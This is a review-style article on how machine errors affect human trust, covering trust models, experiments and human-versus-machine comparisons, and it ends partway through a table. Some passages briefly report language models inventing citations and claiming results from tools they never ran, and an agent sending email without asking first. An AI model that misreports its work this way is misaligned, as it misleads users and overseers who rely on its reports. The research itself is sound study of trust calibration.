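# How machine errors damage trust, and whether the damage depends on the type of machine

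## What is a trust violation, and when does low reliability cause one?

A trust violation is an event that makes a person see someone or something as less trustworthy. Psychologists have long studied such events between people, and researchers now study them between people and machines too. That work began with autopilots and factory controllers and has moved on to robots, diagnostic software and chatbots. With machines, the violation is often a false output, meaning any wrong result, such as a false alarm, a missed case, a wrong recommendation or an invented fact.

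Health-care machines are devices, robots or programs that people use for diagnosis, monitoring, treatment or health advice. Digital assistants are general-purpose voice or text tools that people use for everyday tasks. Many people believe that users react more strongly to errors by a health-care machine than to errors by an assistant, and stay wary for longer. Testing that belief requires distinguishing trust in a machine from use of it and from the quality of its outputs, because each can change without the others.

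### Trust, reliance and reliability

Trust is a person's willingness to be vulnerable to a machine because they expect it to serve their goal. This definition combines two older ones. In 1995, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions. In their 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, Lee and See defined it as an attitude of expecting an agent to help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose.

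Reliance is acting on a machine's output. Lee and See distinguished trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour, because other factors also affect whether people rely on a machine. For example, an operator may trust a controller but have no time to switch it on. Reliability is how often a machine's outputs are correct under stated conditions of use.

A machine's reliability, a person's trust in it and their reliance on it can change separately. For example, a town rebuilds its centre, and a navigation app gives more wrong routes because its maps are out of date. A driver who hasn't been there lately trusts the app as much as ever and would still follow it, so only its reliability has changed. Then a friend complains that the app sent him up a closed road. The driver now trusts it less, but she follows it that evening because she has to find an unfamiliar address and has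 no other map. Some months later, she stops using the app for her commute because she knows the way to her new job, so her reliance has fallen even though her opinion of the app hasn't changed.

Researchers have found that people's reliance on AI does not always match their trust in it. In interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students trusted AI answers less than answers from human experts but used AI more, because it was always available and nobody would judge them for asking. One admitted to using it "way more than I probably should". *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) cites an experiment in which the complexity and uncertainty of a task changed how much people relied on an AI system but not how much they trusted it.

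Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the machine is on the task. Overreliance is acting on outputs that one should have rejected, and underreliance is rejecting outputs that one should have used. Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when its automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper-mill operators refused to use automated controllers and lost much of the benefit the controllers offered.

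### Ability, integrity and benevolence

In *A Literature Review of Trust Repair in HRI* (human–robot interaction, 2022), Esterwood and Robert sort trust violations by which expectation the machine failed to meet. In an ability violation, the person concludes that the machine performs badly. In an integrity violation, the person thinks the machine has been dishonest or broken a principle, as when a robot acts against a teammate after promising not to. In a benevolence violation, the person suspects that the machine bears them ill will or works for somebody else. They found no robot study that had explicitly tested benevolence violations.

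One blood-sugar monitor could in principle produce all three. A wrong reading is an ability violation. If the screen shows a fresh reading when the sensor took none, the owner may suspect dishonesty. And if she notices that the advice always leads to the manufacturer's own supplements, she may decide that the device was never meant for her benefit. Her reading of the event settles which kind of violation it is. It may also matter for trust repair, meaning any rise in trust above its level just after the violation. (Repair is complete when trust is back where it stood before.)

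People usually read a false output as an ability violation. Trust between people depends heavily on what we think the other person intends, while trust in machines depends more on expected performance, according to *Why do we Trust Chatbots?* (2026). An experiment described in *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) fits this pattern. A robot was made to fail a delivery task, and participants' ratings of its competence fell more steeply than their ratings of its warmth or its decision-making.

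*Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (Banks, 2025) came closer to the question of motive. Banks interviewed 28 people about bad behaviour by language models. Many mentioned inaccurate output, including hallucination, which is output that is fluent but false. Banks notes that these errors could count as violations of honesty if one takes an AI to be an agent capable of deceiving. She also showed the interviewees a mock conversation in which a chatbot advised someone to write a paper with no logical order. Nineteen complained that it wasn't doing its job, and 11 thought something was wrong with it, such as a hack or poor training. Those complaints concern ability, but 16 interviewees objected that the chatbot was arguing or forcing its ideas on the user, so people don't always see plainly bad advice as mere incompetence.

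The false outputs that people do call dishonest tend to involve invention. In *My AI is Lying to Me*, Massenon, Gambo and colleagues (2025) searched about 3 million reviews of 90 AI apps and confirmed 350 reports of hallucination by hand. Factual errors made up 38% of these reports. In another 15%, the reviewer thought the app had made up a detail, a product feature or a source, and "lie" was among the words that clustered in these complaints. The study can't show how often people see false outputs as lies, because its search terms included "bot is lying".

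An invented source seems especially likely to provoke an accusation of dishonesty, because a citation implies that someone looked something up, whereas a wrong date looks like a gap in knowledge. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) describes language models that cite papers that don't exist, and others that report results from a software tool they never ran. A user who discovers this can't easily attribute it to ignorance, especially if the model sounded confident. In *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026), nearly a quarter of the 87 student comments on hallucination concerned wrong or non-existent sources, and several students said that the model's confidence could mislead people.

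When a chatbot identifies itself as AI, users appear to become less uncomfortable with inaccurate answers but more uncomfortable with answers that seem deceptive. Texas A&M's *Research finds hotel booking chatbots can 'creep out' customers* (2026) reports both effects from a survey of 340 adults in the United Kingdom who had booked hotels through chatbots. The researchers explain the reduced discomfort with inaccurate answers by users blaming the technology's limits rather than deliberate deception.

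Users can be wrong about whether a machine is deceiving them. A model can produce a fake citation without any plan to mislead, and, as *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) points out, a machine can steer a person by disclosing only some facts, even if all of them are true.

Some scholars think words like "trust" and "betrayal" don't apply to machines. In *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?*, Wacquez, Zibetti and colleagues (2025) draw on sociology to argue that betrayal requires self-interest and an intention to harm. A robot can therefore disappoint people but not betray them, and people may only rely on it rather than trust it. *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) takes a similar view of diagnostic software, on the ground that trust in the ordinary sense depends on the other party's good will. This account of trust seems right for friendship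 and marriage. But Wacquez and colleagues also accept that people project expectations onto robots and react to a breach much as they would with a person, and the experiments measure that reaction.

### The reliability that a user sees

A manufacturer can measure reliability over thousands of cases with known answers. A user meets a small share of the outputs, and often an unrepresentative one. Suppose an alarm detects an illness. It sounds for 90% of the people who are ill and stays silent for 90% of those who are healthy, and 1% of the people it monitors are ill. Among 1,000 people the results look like this:

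| | Ill | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm sounds | 9 | 99 | 108 |
| Alarm stays silent | 1 | 891 | 892 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The alarm is correct in 900 cases out of 1,000, but when it sounds, it is right only 9 times out of 108. A nurse who answers it meets eleven false alarms for every true one, and has little reason to notice the 891 times it was correctly silent. In a clinic where half the patients were ill, the same alarm would be right 9 times out of 10 when it sounded. A reliability figure therefore means little without the conditions of use.

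Real products show the same imbalance. *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care* (Starke, Gille and colleagues, 2025) describes an approved system that sorts chest X-rays. In a test on about 10,000 Finnish scans, it flagged 99.8% of the abnormal ones but cleared only 36.4% of the normal ones, sending the rest to a radiologist. Its designers accepted these false alarms so that it would miss very few abnormal scans. Because the scans it clears need no radiologist, the radiologists, who are best placed to judge the system, see its false alarms but few of its correct all-clears.

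### When a false output costs trust

A false output violates trust only if the person notices it and had expected better. Many errors go unnoticed. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) catalogues 100 fabricated citations that expert reviewers let through in papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. A reviewer who believes a citation is real has no reason to think less of the software that produced it. Sometimes people see a failure but don't recognise it as one. Participants in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) often thought a robot that had frozen was pausing because it was "processing".

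People can also learn of a machine's errors long after they happen. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 187 users of language models, mostly in Germany and Switzerland. A few appear to have lost trust during the survey, when the questionnaire showed them an example of a hallucination, although any errors they had received themselves were months old. One wrote that "now every answer AI has ever given me makes me feel insecure".

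The same survey suggests the second condition matters too. About two thirds of the users had come across hallucinations, yet 49% reported that their trust was unchanged. Some of them may never have expected accuracy; one respondent had been "very skeptical from the beginning". But the percentages alone don't distinguish those people from users who didn't mind the errors.

A machine can lose trust while working correctly if it does something its user doesn't expect. In *Taxonomy of Trust-Relevant Failures and Mitigation Strategies*, Tolmeijer, Weiss and colleagues (2020) separate system failures, such as a crash, from what they call expectation failures. Their example is a robot that drives off in the middle of an interaction because its battery needs charging. The robot is doing what its designers intended, but the user is baffled. The researchers estimate that unexpected behavior like this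 can hurt trust more than a software fault.

Low reliability causes a violation indirectly, when errors reach the user and the machine performs worse than the user had counted on. Over many encounters, reliability and trust are strongly linked. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) cites a meta-analytic correlation of 0.60 between a robot's reliability and people's trust in it, compared with 0.22 for a person's general tendency to trust. The higher correlation still leaves well over half of the variation in trust unexplained, and it doesn't show how trust changes from one error to the next.

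### What "type of machine" bundles together

A hospital robot and a phone assistant differ in several ways, any of which could explain why people react to them differently. The most obvious difference is the field of use. Pak and colleagues (2017), in *Does the domain of technology impact user trust*, expected the field to affect trust and noted that earlier studies had not compared fields within a single experiment. Settings also vary within health care. Starke and colleagues, a panel of 18 experts, examined five uses of AI in health care, from diagnosis to resource allocation, and concluded that trust depends on the setting, the people involved and the public mood around the technology.

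The severity of an error is how much harm follows if someone acts on the false output. It is easy to confuse with the field in which the machine is used. A fitness tracker is a health-care machine, but miscounting steps does little harm, while a phone assistant that gives the wrong dose of a painkiller could put someone in hospital. An experiment that compares a grave medical error with a trivial household one therefore tests severity at least as much as machine type.

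A machine's social role also matters. People treat some machines as instruments and others as advisers or companions. *Why do we Trust Chatbots?* argues that conversation alone makes trust in chatbots higher, faster to form and less well calibrated than trust in industrial automation. Machines also differ in whether they have a body. Esterwood and Robert excluded chatbots from their review of physical robots, so their conclusions may not apply to phone voice assistants.

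Finally, some machines act rather than only inform. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer-science students complete five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, an AI agent that can handle files and send messages by itself. Students trusted the agent least (3.10 out of 5) and most wanted it to ask permission first (4.65) when it drafted and sent an email to a professor. They did not react the same way when it checked which version of an assignment to submit, although the stakes were higher. Students also objected to actions they had not seen in advance, even when they rated the result a success, which looks more like a complaint about integrity than about ability.

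Pochampally and colleagues attribute the drop to actions that are irreversible and visible to outsiders. Because they used only one email task, they couldn't separate the effects of those two features. They also couldn't rule out that the drop came from having the agent act at all, since in the assignment check it only had to report what it found.

### How researchers measure trust

Most studies measure trust with one of a great many questionnaires. Razin and Feigh (2023), in *Converging Measures and an Emergent Model*, found that these ranged from one question to scales with many factors, and often used different names for the same thing. The most frequently used, according to *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, is a 12-item checklist that Jian and colleagues published in 2000. Its items cover deceptiveness, reliability and integrity, and researchers often add them into one score, so a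 lower score after an error doesn't show whether people now think the machine is incompetent or dishonest.

Researchers can instead watch what people do. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* counts how often screeners agree when a detection aid signals a forbidden object and, separately, how often they agree when it signals none. It calls the first "compliance" and uses "reliance" only for the second, though both are ways of acting on an output. Separate counts are useful for a device like the alarm above, whose silences deserve far more confidence than its warnings. Behaviour is also ambiguous, because a person who agrees with a machine may have reached the same answer alone, as *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out.

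The two methods don't always give matching results. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* cites one study that found a strong relationship between them and others that found a wide gap, including a conversational-bot experiment that introduced the term "trust reliance paradox" for this gap. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) repeats a warning from earlier reviews against treating observed dependence on a machine as a sign that it is trustworthy. For example, a nurse whose hospital requires her to answer every alarm will do so whatever she thinks of the device.

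## How does a false output change a person's trust?

A person's trust changes in steps after a false output. The person starts with some expectation of the machine, notices that an output was wrong, looks for an explanation, revises their trust and may then use the machine differently. *When Trust Breaks* (Meywirth, Janson and Söllner, 2026), a review of 62 studies, describes a similar sequence with an extra stage for how the offending party responds, which mainly concerns repair. The process can stop early, for example if the person never notices the error or finds a good excuse for it.

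### From expectation to behaviour

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, imagine an elderly woman whose home robot reminds her of a monthly check-up. She goes without looking at her calendar and learns at the doctor's office that the doctor had moved the appointment and the robot had not recorded the change.

She probably expected the reminder to be right because earlier ones had been. People also form expectations from what others tell them. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) cites a finding that users' willingness to accept an imperfect AI depends on how someone describes its likely errors beforehand.

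The woman knows about this error because the receptionist has just told her. Most people who use machine advice get no such correction. According to research by Lu and Yin, cited in *The Belief Update Gate*, people who get little feedback on a machine's performance use rules of thumb, which can lead them to rely on it too much or too little.

Next she looks for an explanation. If she decides that the robot's software is poor, she sees the error as an ability violation. If she finds out that the office never sent the new date, she may not blame the robot at all. People can draw opposite lessons from similar events. Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, showed people an image classifier that got one image in 14 wrong. One participant, who was moderating social media images, saw the error first and thought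 the classifier was bad, but changed their mind after a run of correct answers. Another, who was screening images for a military, saw the same pattern and concluded that a human should always check the machine.

Even if the woman now trusts the robot less, she may keep relying on it because phoning the office before each appointment is too much trouble. Freel and colleagues cite an older experiment in which people kept relying on an automated engine monitor after a simulated catastrophic failure.

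### A simple updating model

How far does trust fall? Researchers have tried to answer this with a formula that counts successes and failures:

trust = S / (S + F)

S and F are the weighted counts of the machine's successes and failures, so trust lies between 0 and 1. Both counts start above zero because people have some opinion of a machine before they first use it. Each success then adds to S and each failure to F.

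If trust is S / (S + F), where S counts successes and F counts failures, a user with S = 8 and F = 2 has a trust of 0.80. If a false output adds 1 to F, just as a success adds 1 to S, trust falls to 8/11, or 0.73, and four successes restore it. If a false output adds 4 to F, trust falls to 8/14, or 0.57, and restoring it takes 16 successes. These weights are illustrative and don't come from an experiment.

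By the same arithmetic, if a success counts as 1 and a failure counts as *w*, trust returns to its level before the failure, *t*, after *w* × *t*/(1 − *t*) successes. The higher that level was, the more successes it needs to recover. If *w* is 1, trust recovers after four successes when *t* is 0.80, but after 19 when *t* is 0.95.

Experience makes the initial fall smaller. A user with S = 80 and F = 20 also has a trust of 0.80, but a failure with a weight of 4 lowers it only to 0.77. Trust still takes 16 successes to return to 0.80, because each success also moves it less.

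When trust is high, a failure changes it more than a success does, even if the two have equal weight. Starting from S = 8 and F = 2, one success raises trust by about 0.02 and one failure lowers it by about 0.07. So a stronger reaction to failures than to successes doesn't show that people weigh failures more heavily, because their trust may have had little room to rise.

Counting failures more heavily than successes does have a lasting effect, though. Suppose a machine is right 90% of the time. Trust eventually settles at 0.90 if failures and successes count equally, but at about 0.69 if failures count four times as much, so a person who weighed failures that heavily would keep underrating the machine.

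### What the fitted values show

Guo and Yang recount that Lee and Moray proposed an earlier model, for process control, in 1992. In that model, too, a person's trust depends on their trust a moment earlier, as well as on how well the task is going and whether the automation has failed. Most researchers still measured trust only once, usually at the end of an experiment.

Guo and Yang published the updating model to predict trust between measurements. They treat trust as a range of likely values whose average is S/(S + F), and they estimate four numbers for each person: the two starting counts, the weight of a success and the weight of a failure. They tested the model on data from 39 people who steered four simulated drones while looking for threats in the drones' images. An automatic detector, which was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, helped with the search. Participants rated their trust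 after each of 100 trials.

The updating model's typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for a version of Lee and Moray's model on the same data. The updating model had some help from each person's real ratings, which it received for the first ten trials and then once every ten trials. When the researchers supplied a rating only every 25 trials, its error rose to 0.085. The model also fitted some people badly, including a few whose ratings swung up and down. Four participants reported very low trust almost throughout.

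Chung and Yang (2024), in *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, ran a similar drone task with 130 people and a worse detector, which was right between 62% and 70% of the time. They sorted participants into three groups. "Bayesian decision makers" updated their trust much as the formula predicts, "disbelievers" had low trust throughout, and "oscillators" had trust that fluctuated widely. The average fitted weights were:

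| Group | People | Weight of a success | Weight of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian decision makers | 91 | 2.21 | 1.88 |
| Disbelievers | 25 | 0.43 | 6.48 |
| Oscillators | 14 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| Everyone | 130 | 1.64 | 2.57 |

Averaged across everyone, a failure counted about 1.6 times as much as a success, much less than the fourfold weight in the worked example. Even that average is misleading, because the disbelievers account for the extra weight on failures. In the largest group, a failure counted slightly less than a success. A failure would still have moved a typical member of that group about 1.5 times as far as a success, because their trust was already above the midpoint.

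The starting counts in the largest group were also very high, averaging about 232 for successes and 128 for failures. For someone with those values, one failure would lower trust from 0.644 to 0.640. These averages may not describe any real person, but they suggest that most participants hardly reacted to a single error. That was reasonable, because they had already seen both false alarms and misses in practice trials, and the detector went on to make at least 30 errors in 100 trials.

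### Differences between people

The disbelievers followed the detector without checking on 18% of trials, compared with 42% for the Bayesian decision makers, and they looked at the images themselves far more often. Their scores for spotting threats were not significantly different from anyone else's, but they did worse than the Bayesian decision makers at the steering task, which they had to leave each time they checked an image.

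Disbelievers expected less of automation before they began, and they tended to score higher on neuroticism, though that difference was marginal. Oscillators scored higher than the others on positive mood. Chung and Yang used seven traits to predict which group a person would fall into and were right 70% of the time. Guessing "Bayesian decision maker" for everyone would have been just as accurate, because 91 of the 130 participants were in that group. Unlike that guess, though, the prediction correctly identified some of the disbelievers and oscillators.

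Chung and Yang describe a driving study by Liu and colleagues that grouped people differently, as confident or sceptical. The confident group started with more trust, lost it more slowly after a violation and regained more of it. An average recovery curve can therefore hide both those who lost little trust and those who never regained it.

### Early and late errors

In the updating model, the order of events does not affect the final level of trust. Suppose a user starts at S = 8 and F = 2, and then sees ten successes and one failure with a weight of 4. If the failure comes first, trust drops from 0.80 to 0.57 and then climbs to 0.75. If it comes last, trust rises to 0.90 and then drops to 0.75. The early failure causes a larger immediate drop, so whether early errors appear more damaging may depend on when a researcher measures trust.

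*The Trust Recovery Journey* (Kahr, Rooks and colleagues, 2024) tracked trust across 14 legal cases. Its 208 participants evaluated each case before and after seeing advice from an algorithm that made an error either early or late in the series. Trust fell significantly after both early and late errors but recovered quickly. Reliance fell significantly only after early errors, and it also recovered. The researchers conclude that late errors do less damage because people have had time to build up trust. This fits the model's prediction that trust falls less for an experienced user.

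Freel and colleagues asked about trust only once, after the last image. They divided 364 people among 16 conditions, which varied the setting and the error's severity and timing. Some participants saw no error. Average trust was 3.11 out of 5 when the error came first and 3.01 when it came last, a small difference. Trust was lowest, at 2.72, when the last image produced a severe error, and was 3.35 when it produced a mild one.

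Their result can easily be overstated. The significant differences they list are between a late severe error in the military setting and either mild errors or no error. They list none between late and early severe errors. When they left out the participants who saw no error, the combined effect of timing and severity was no longer significant (p = 0.08). The evidence that severity matters is stronger, since severe errors left lower trust overall than mild ones (3.03 against 3.27).

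A student project, Mesters's *When the AI is wrong*, found a clearer effect of timing. In a simulated chemical plant job, 197 people estimated how much of an image was orange, with a recommendation from an AI assistant. They rated the assistant as less trustworthy when its error came late than when it came early, although Mesters had expected early errors to do more harm. They followed its advice to the same degree in both conditions.

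If people give recent events extra weight, a late error will leave lower trust at the end of a session than an early one. The basic formula can't produce that result, but a version that gradually reduces the weight of old successes and failures could. That version could still produce a larger immediate fall in trust after an early error, when the person has little other evidence about the machine.

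There is little evidence on how errors affect trust. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a systematic review by Abramson, Sora-Cardenas and colleagues (2026), included 33 papers from January 2023 to June 2025, of which only two dealt mainly with errors: the experiments by Kahr and Freel. The reviewers see the two as conflicting over timing, which they attribute to context, but agreeing that trust can recover fairly quickly if the machine then performs well. The conflict seems at least as likely to come from when participants were questioned. The agreement is also weaker than it looks, because Freel and colleagues never measured the same person's trust twice. Their evidence of recovery comes mostly from what participants wrote afterwards.

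### When the errors continue

Studying people's reactions to a single error reveals little about how their trust changes as a machine gets worse. *Interacting with fallible AI* (2025) describes experiments in which 131 people sorted images with the help of what they thought was an AI. Some judged whether pictures were real or AI-generated, and others sorted geometric shapes. The advice was right about 90% of the time for three blocks of trials. Its accuracy then fell to 75%, 60% and 45% in the next three blocks and returned to 90% for the last three.

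Participants noticed that the advice had got worse, and by the end of the bad phase they reported less trust and more distrust than before. But noticing this didn't show them which answers were wrong, and they still followed a good deal of the wrong advice. On those images they did worse than they had done alone in an earlier session. When the advice improved, their performance returned to its earlier level but didn't exceed it, though the researchers had expected people to become better at rejecting errors.

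Trust can even rise while errors continue. In *Do Mistakes Matter?* (2024), people's ratings of a bathing robot's reliability and competence fell when it began to make mistakes, then climbed almost back to their starting point even though the mistakes continued. Under the updating model, a steady mix of successes and failures that has lowered trust should keep lowering it, but more and more slowly. The paper has no firm explanation for the rebound, but suggests that participants may have seen these errors as less severe than those of a feeding robot in the same study. People may also have learned that the errors did no harm, and so changed what they counted as a failure.

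*The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions*, a 2025 doctoral dissertation, combines several laboratory experiments with interviews of logistics workers who had used an AI planning tool for years. It concludes that people become more tolerant of a system's errors as they grow familiar with it, and that this tolerance may not always be appropriate. It also reports that first experiences can anchor behaviour, so people rely on a machine too much or too little for a while after its performance changes.

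### Errors on easy tasks

The basic formula gives every failure the same weight, but people react more strongly to errors on easy tasks. If a translation program mistranslates "good morning", many users will wonder what else it gets wrong. They are less likely to wonder this when it garbles a clause in a contract, because most people find contracts hard too.

Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson wrote about this effect in a 2006 paper on automated aids that failed at tasks their operators found easy. Later researchers have found it with AI. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites an experiment by Papenmeier and colleagues in which people thought a predictive model was less accurate if it made errors on tasks the researchers had labelled "easy" instead of "difficult" or "impossible". Raux and Dreyfuss found much the same.

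The 2026 paper's explanation is that an error on an easy task surprises users more and makes them less certain how the tool will perform. People also tend to assume that anyone who can do hard things can do easy ones, so a failure at an easy task makes them doubt the tool's ability at other tasks. This inference is sensible for a human colleague but less safe for a machine, because the tasks that are hard for a machine may not be the ones that are hard for people. A program that miscounts the letters in a word may still translate a contract well, and a user who abandons it over the miscount could lose a useful tool.

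Users also notice errors on easy questions more readily, because they are more likely to know the answer. A mistake on a hard question may pass for expertise. The errors users notice are therefore likely to underrepresent those on hard questions, which often matter more.

### False alarms, misses and other kinds of error

False alarms and misses can affect trust differently. Freel and colleagues tested only false alarms, partly because people had responded differently to misses when the team tried out its images. They cite research by Kocielnik and colleagues suggesting that people's tolerance for false alarms depends on how serious they think the consequences of ignoring one would be. For example, someone might put up with a smoke detector that reacts to toast, but turn off rain alerts on their phone after repeated false warnings.

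A single trust score can't capture this difference. The least reliable detector in Chung and Yang's experiment was much like the illness alarm described earlier. Its warnings were right 8 times out of 44, and its all-clears were right 54 times out of 56. But participants rated their trust on a single scale, and the model adds the same amount to F for a false alarm as for a miss.

Some differences between errors seem to affect trust less than one might expect. In *Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria* (Harris, Capiola and colleagues, 2025), 130 people supervised a program that sorted pictures of cats and dogs. Half of them saw it make mistakes on cats and dogs, which it had supposedly learned to recognise. The others saw it make mistakes on squirrels and other small animals it had never learned. The researchers expected people to be more forgiving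 of mistakes on the unfamiliar animals. Participants who saw those mistakes felt they understood better how the program worked, but the two groups didn't differ in how well they thought it performed or how willing they were to rely on it.

The program marked all of these mistakes as low-confidence, and it got a third of the pictures wrong. Participants may have cared more about the number of errors, or about being warned, than about why each error happened.

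### Invented answers

The updating model assumes that users learn straight away whether an output was right, so it doesn't fit fabrications by language models well. A student who receives an invented citation may count it as a correct output for weeks.

Discovering a false output can damage her trust more than that one failure would, because it can also change how she counts the model's earlier answers. Suppose again, only as an illustration, that S = 8 and F = 2, and that every event counts as 1. An ordinary error would lower her trust to 0.73. But if the fake citation leads her to check earlier answers, and three that she had counted as successes are also false, then S falls to 5 and F rises to 6. Her trust drops to 0.45, and it would take 19 successes to bring it back to 0.80, compared with 4 after an ordinary error. She may also see the invention as dishonesty, which could lead her to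 give it more weight than a mistake that looks honest.

Martell, Baweja and Dreslin (2025), in *Mitigative Strategies for Recovering from Large Language Model Trust Violations*, tested a simpler case. They showed 68 people a language model's answers to 20 trivia questions, with an error in the third. After each answer, participants rated how reliable that answer was and how much they trusted the model overall. Trust dropped immediately after the error, then recovered quickly at first and more slowly later. It took far longer to recover than the reliability ratings did.

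Part of that gap between reliability ratings and trust is to be expected, because a correct answer deserves a high reliability rating whatever came before it, while trust in the model should also reflect the earlier error. The recovery also resembles the updating model, in which each further success adds a little less than the last. But some participants said they still distrusted the model despite its later accuracy.

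Martell and colleagues warn that early errors may damage trust irrevocably, but the seventeen correct answers participants saw in one sitting are too few to establish this. In the worked example, trust needed 16 successes to recover fully from a failure with a weight of 4, and would have needed more if the person had begun with more trust. The experiment also used an ordinary wrong answer that participants rated immediately, so it doesn't show how people react when they discover that a source they have used was invented.

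## Are a machine's errors judged more harshly than a person's?

The experiments so far have tracked only trust in machines, so they can't show whether people would judge a person less harshly for the same mistakes. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, expected that they would. Their example is a driver who leaves the usual route to avoid traffic and gets to work 20 minutes late. Most drivers would forgive themselves for the bad guess, but many would hesitate to use a GPS again if it had made the same mistake.

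### The perfect automation schema

People may be harder on the GPS because they expect machines to be almost perfect. Researchers call this expectation the perfect automation schema, an idea that goes back to experiments Dzindolet and colleagues published in 2002. People know that they make mistakes themselves and allow for mistakes in others. They expect better of a machine, so they trust it more at first, but after an error they trust it less than they would trust a person who had made the same error.

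High expectations alone may not cause that steep drop. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes a questionnaire that measures high expectations separately from "all-or-none beliefs", the belief that automation either works perfectly or doesn't work at all. The two were only weakly related, and only all-or-none beliefs predicted how much trust people lost after an error. Someone who expects a blood-pressure monitor to be very accurate may still take one odd reading calmly, unless she also believes that one odd reading means the monitor is broken.

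### Algorithm aversion

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to choose a human forecaster over a more accurate algorithm. In the first of five studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, 361 people acted as admissions officers and predicted how well business students would do. They would make ten predictions, and had to choose beforehand whether to be paid for their own or for a statistical model's, at $1 for each one close to the truth. Before choosing, some saw 15 of the model's predictions next to the true results, some made 15 predictions themselves and saw how they did, some did both, and some did neither.

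Participants who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it, even when they had seen it predict more accurately than they did. The model's predictions would have earned them $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own. Seeing the model's results also made people less likely to bet on it in a task about airline passenger numbers, where their errors were nearly twice as large as the model's.

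On a 5-point scale, confidence in the model was 3.04 among people who had seen no results and 2.49 among those who had seen the model's results. People's confidence in their own predictions was 2.70 without any results and 2.47 after seeing their own, a difference that was not statistically significant. The larger drop for the model may reflect people's leniency toward themselves rather than a double standard for machines and people. In another of the studies, participants chose between the model and a stranger. Seeing the results lowered confidence in both, by 0.44 for the model and 0.32 for the stranger.

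People also expected more of the model to begin with. In a study of 1,036 people, those who had seen no results expected the model to rank about 30 of the 50 US states exactly right, and themselves to get about 17. The true figures were 6 and 2. People who had seen the model's results expected it to get about 15, and people who had seen their own expected to get about 8. Both estimates were about half as high, so the model's dropped by more only because it started higher. Losing confidence in the model was reasonable, since people had expected five times as many exact answers as it gave. But betting on themselves instead was a mistake, because the model still got three times as many exactly right as they did.

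Later studies make algorithm aversion look weaker and less general. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people and found a small average aversion to AI, about a fifth of a standard deviation. They argue that it varies with context and often results from how researchers study it. In *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025), people who evaluated answers to economic questions did not systematically favour the human ones. However, these results mostly concern whether people prefer humans in general, not how they react to errors.

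### An AI, an older program and an experienced colleague

Psychologists at the Technical University of Berlin tested reactions to errors in 2020 and 2021, in three online experiments with 823 people. Participants made ten decisions with recommendations from an AI, a conventional decision-support program or an experienced human colleague. They assessed loan applications in the first experiment, simulated X-rays in the second and containers at a chemical plant in the third. The researchers told everyone that their adviser was more than 90% reliable. For half the participants, the seventh recommendation was plainly wrong, such as advice to grant a full loan to an applicant with no job and heavy debts.

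Average trust, out of 100, was:

| Task | Colleague | AI | Conventional program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 84.7 | 76.4 | 78.3 |
| X-rays | 82.6 | 65.7 | 69.6 |
| Chemical containers | 78.8 | 66.8 | 67.1 |

Participants trusted the human colleague most in every task, and in the loan and X-ray tasks they were no more forgiving of the colleague's error than of a machine's. This pattern doesn't fit the perfect automation schema, which predicts that people trust machines more than humans before an error and less after it. Participants also trusted the AI and the conventional program to a similar degree, although the researchers had described the AI as an innovative system that learned and the program as a fixed algorithm.

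The experiments may have understated the effect of an error because one mistake in ten was close to what participants had been told to expect. The researchers also excluded 77 people who followed the wrong recommendation exactly, because they couldn't distinguish inattention from too much trust. If those people especially trusted one kind of adviser, excluding them could have hidden a difference.

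### Robots and human teammates

*Trust Violations in Human-Human and Human-Robot Interactions* (Alarcon, Hamdan and colleagues, 2022) paired 44 people with either a human or a humanoid robot in a trust game. Each round, the participant lent the partner up to $13. The partner ran through a virtual maze collecting boxes that earned money, then sent some of the money back. In the third and fourth rounds, the partner ran the maze badly, collected boxes that paid only the partner, or returned less than promised. These behaviors were meant to violate trust in the partner's ability, benevolence and integrity, respectively, and each left the participant with the same return.

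Running badly lowered ratings of the partner's ability more than the other violations did. None of the ratings differed significantly between human and robot partners. But after the violations, people lent more to the robot than to the human, the opposite of what the schema predicts.

With six conditions and about seven people in each, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference in ratings, and the researchers call it underpowered. They suggest that participants may not have thought a robot capable of betrayal. (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, separate errors from deliberate choices in both humans and robots.)

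*Comparing Trust Development in Human and Robot Collaboration* (2026), a master's thesis by Ching Guo from Delft, found that trust fell more after a person's mistake than after a robot's. Forty people built figures from blocks, following spoken instructions from either a person or a humanoid robot in the same room. In the second of three rounds, the instructions left out a block. Overall trust fell by 1.29 points after the person's mistake and by 0.34 after the robot's.

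The overall score hides some important differences:

| Rating | Person, before | Person, after | Robot, before | Robot, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | 6.32 | 4.31 | 6.19 | 4.39 |
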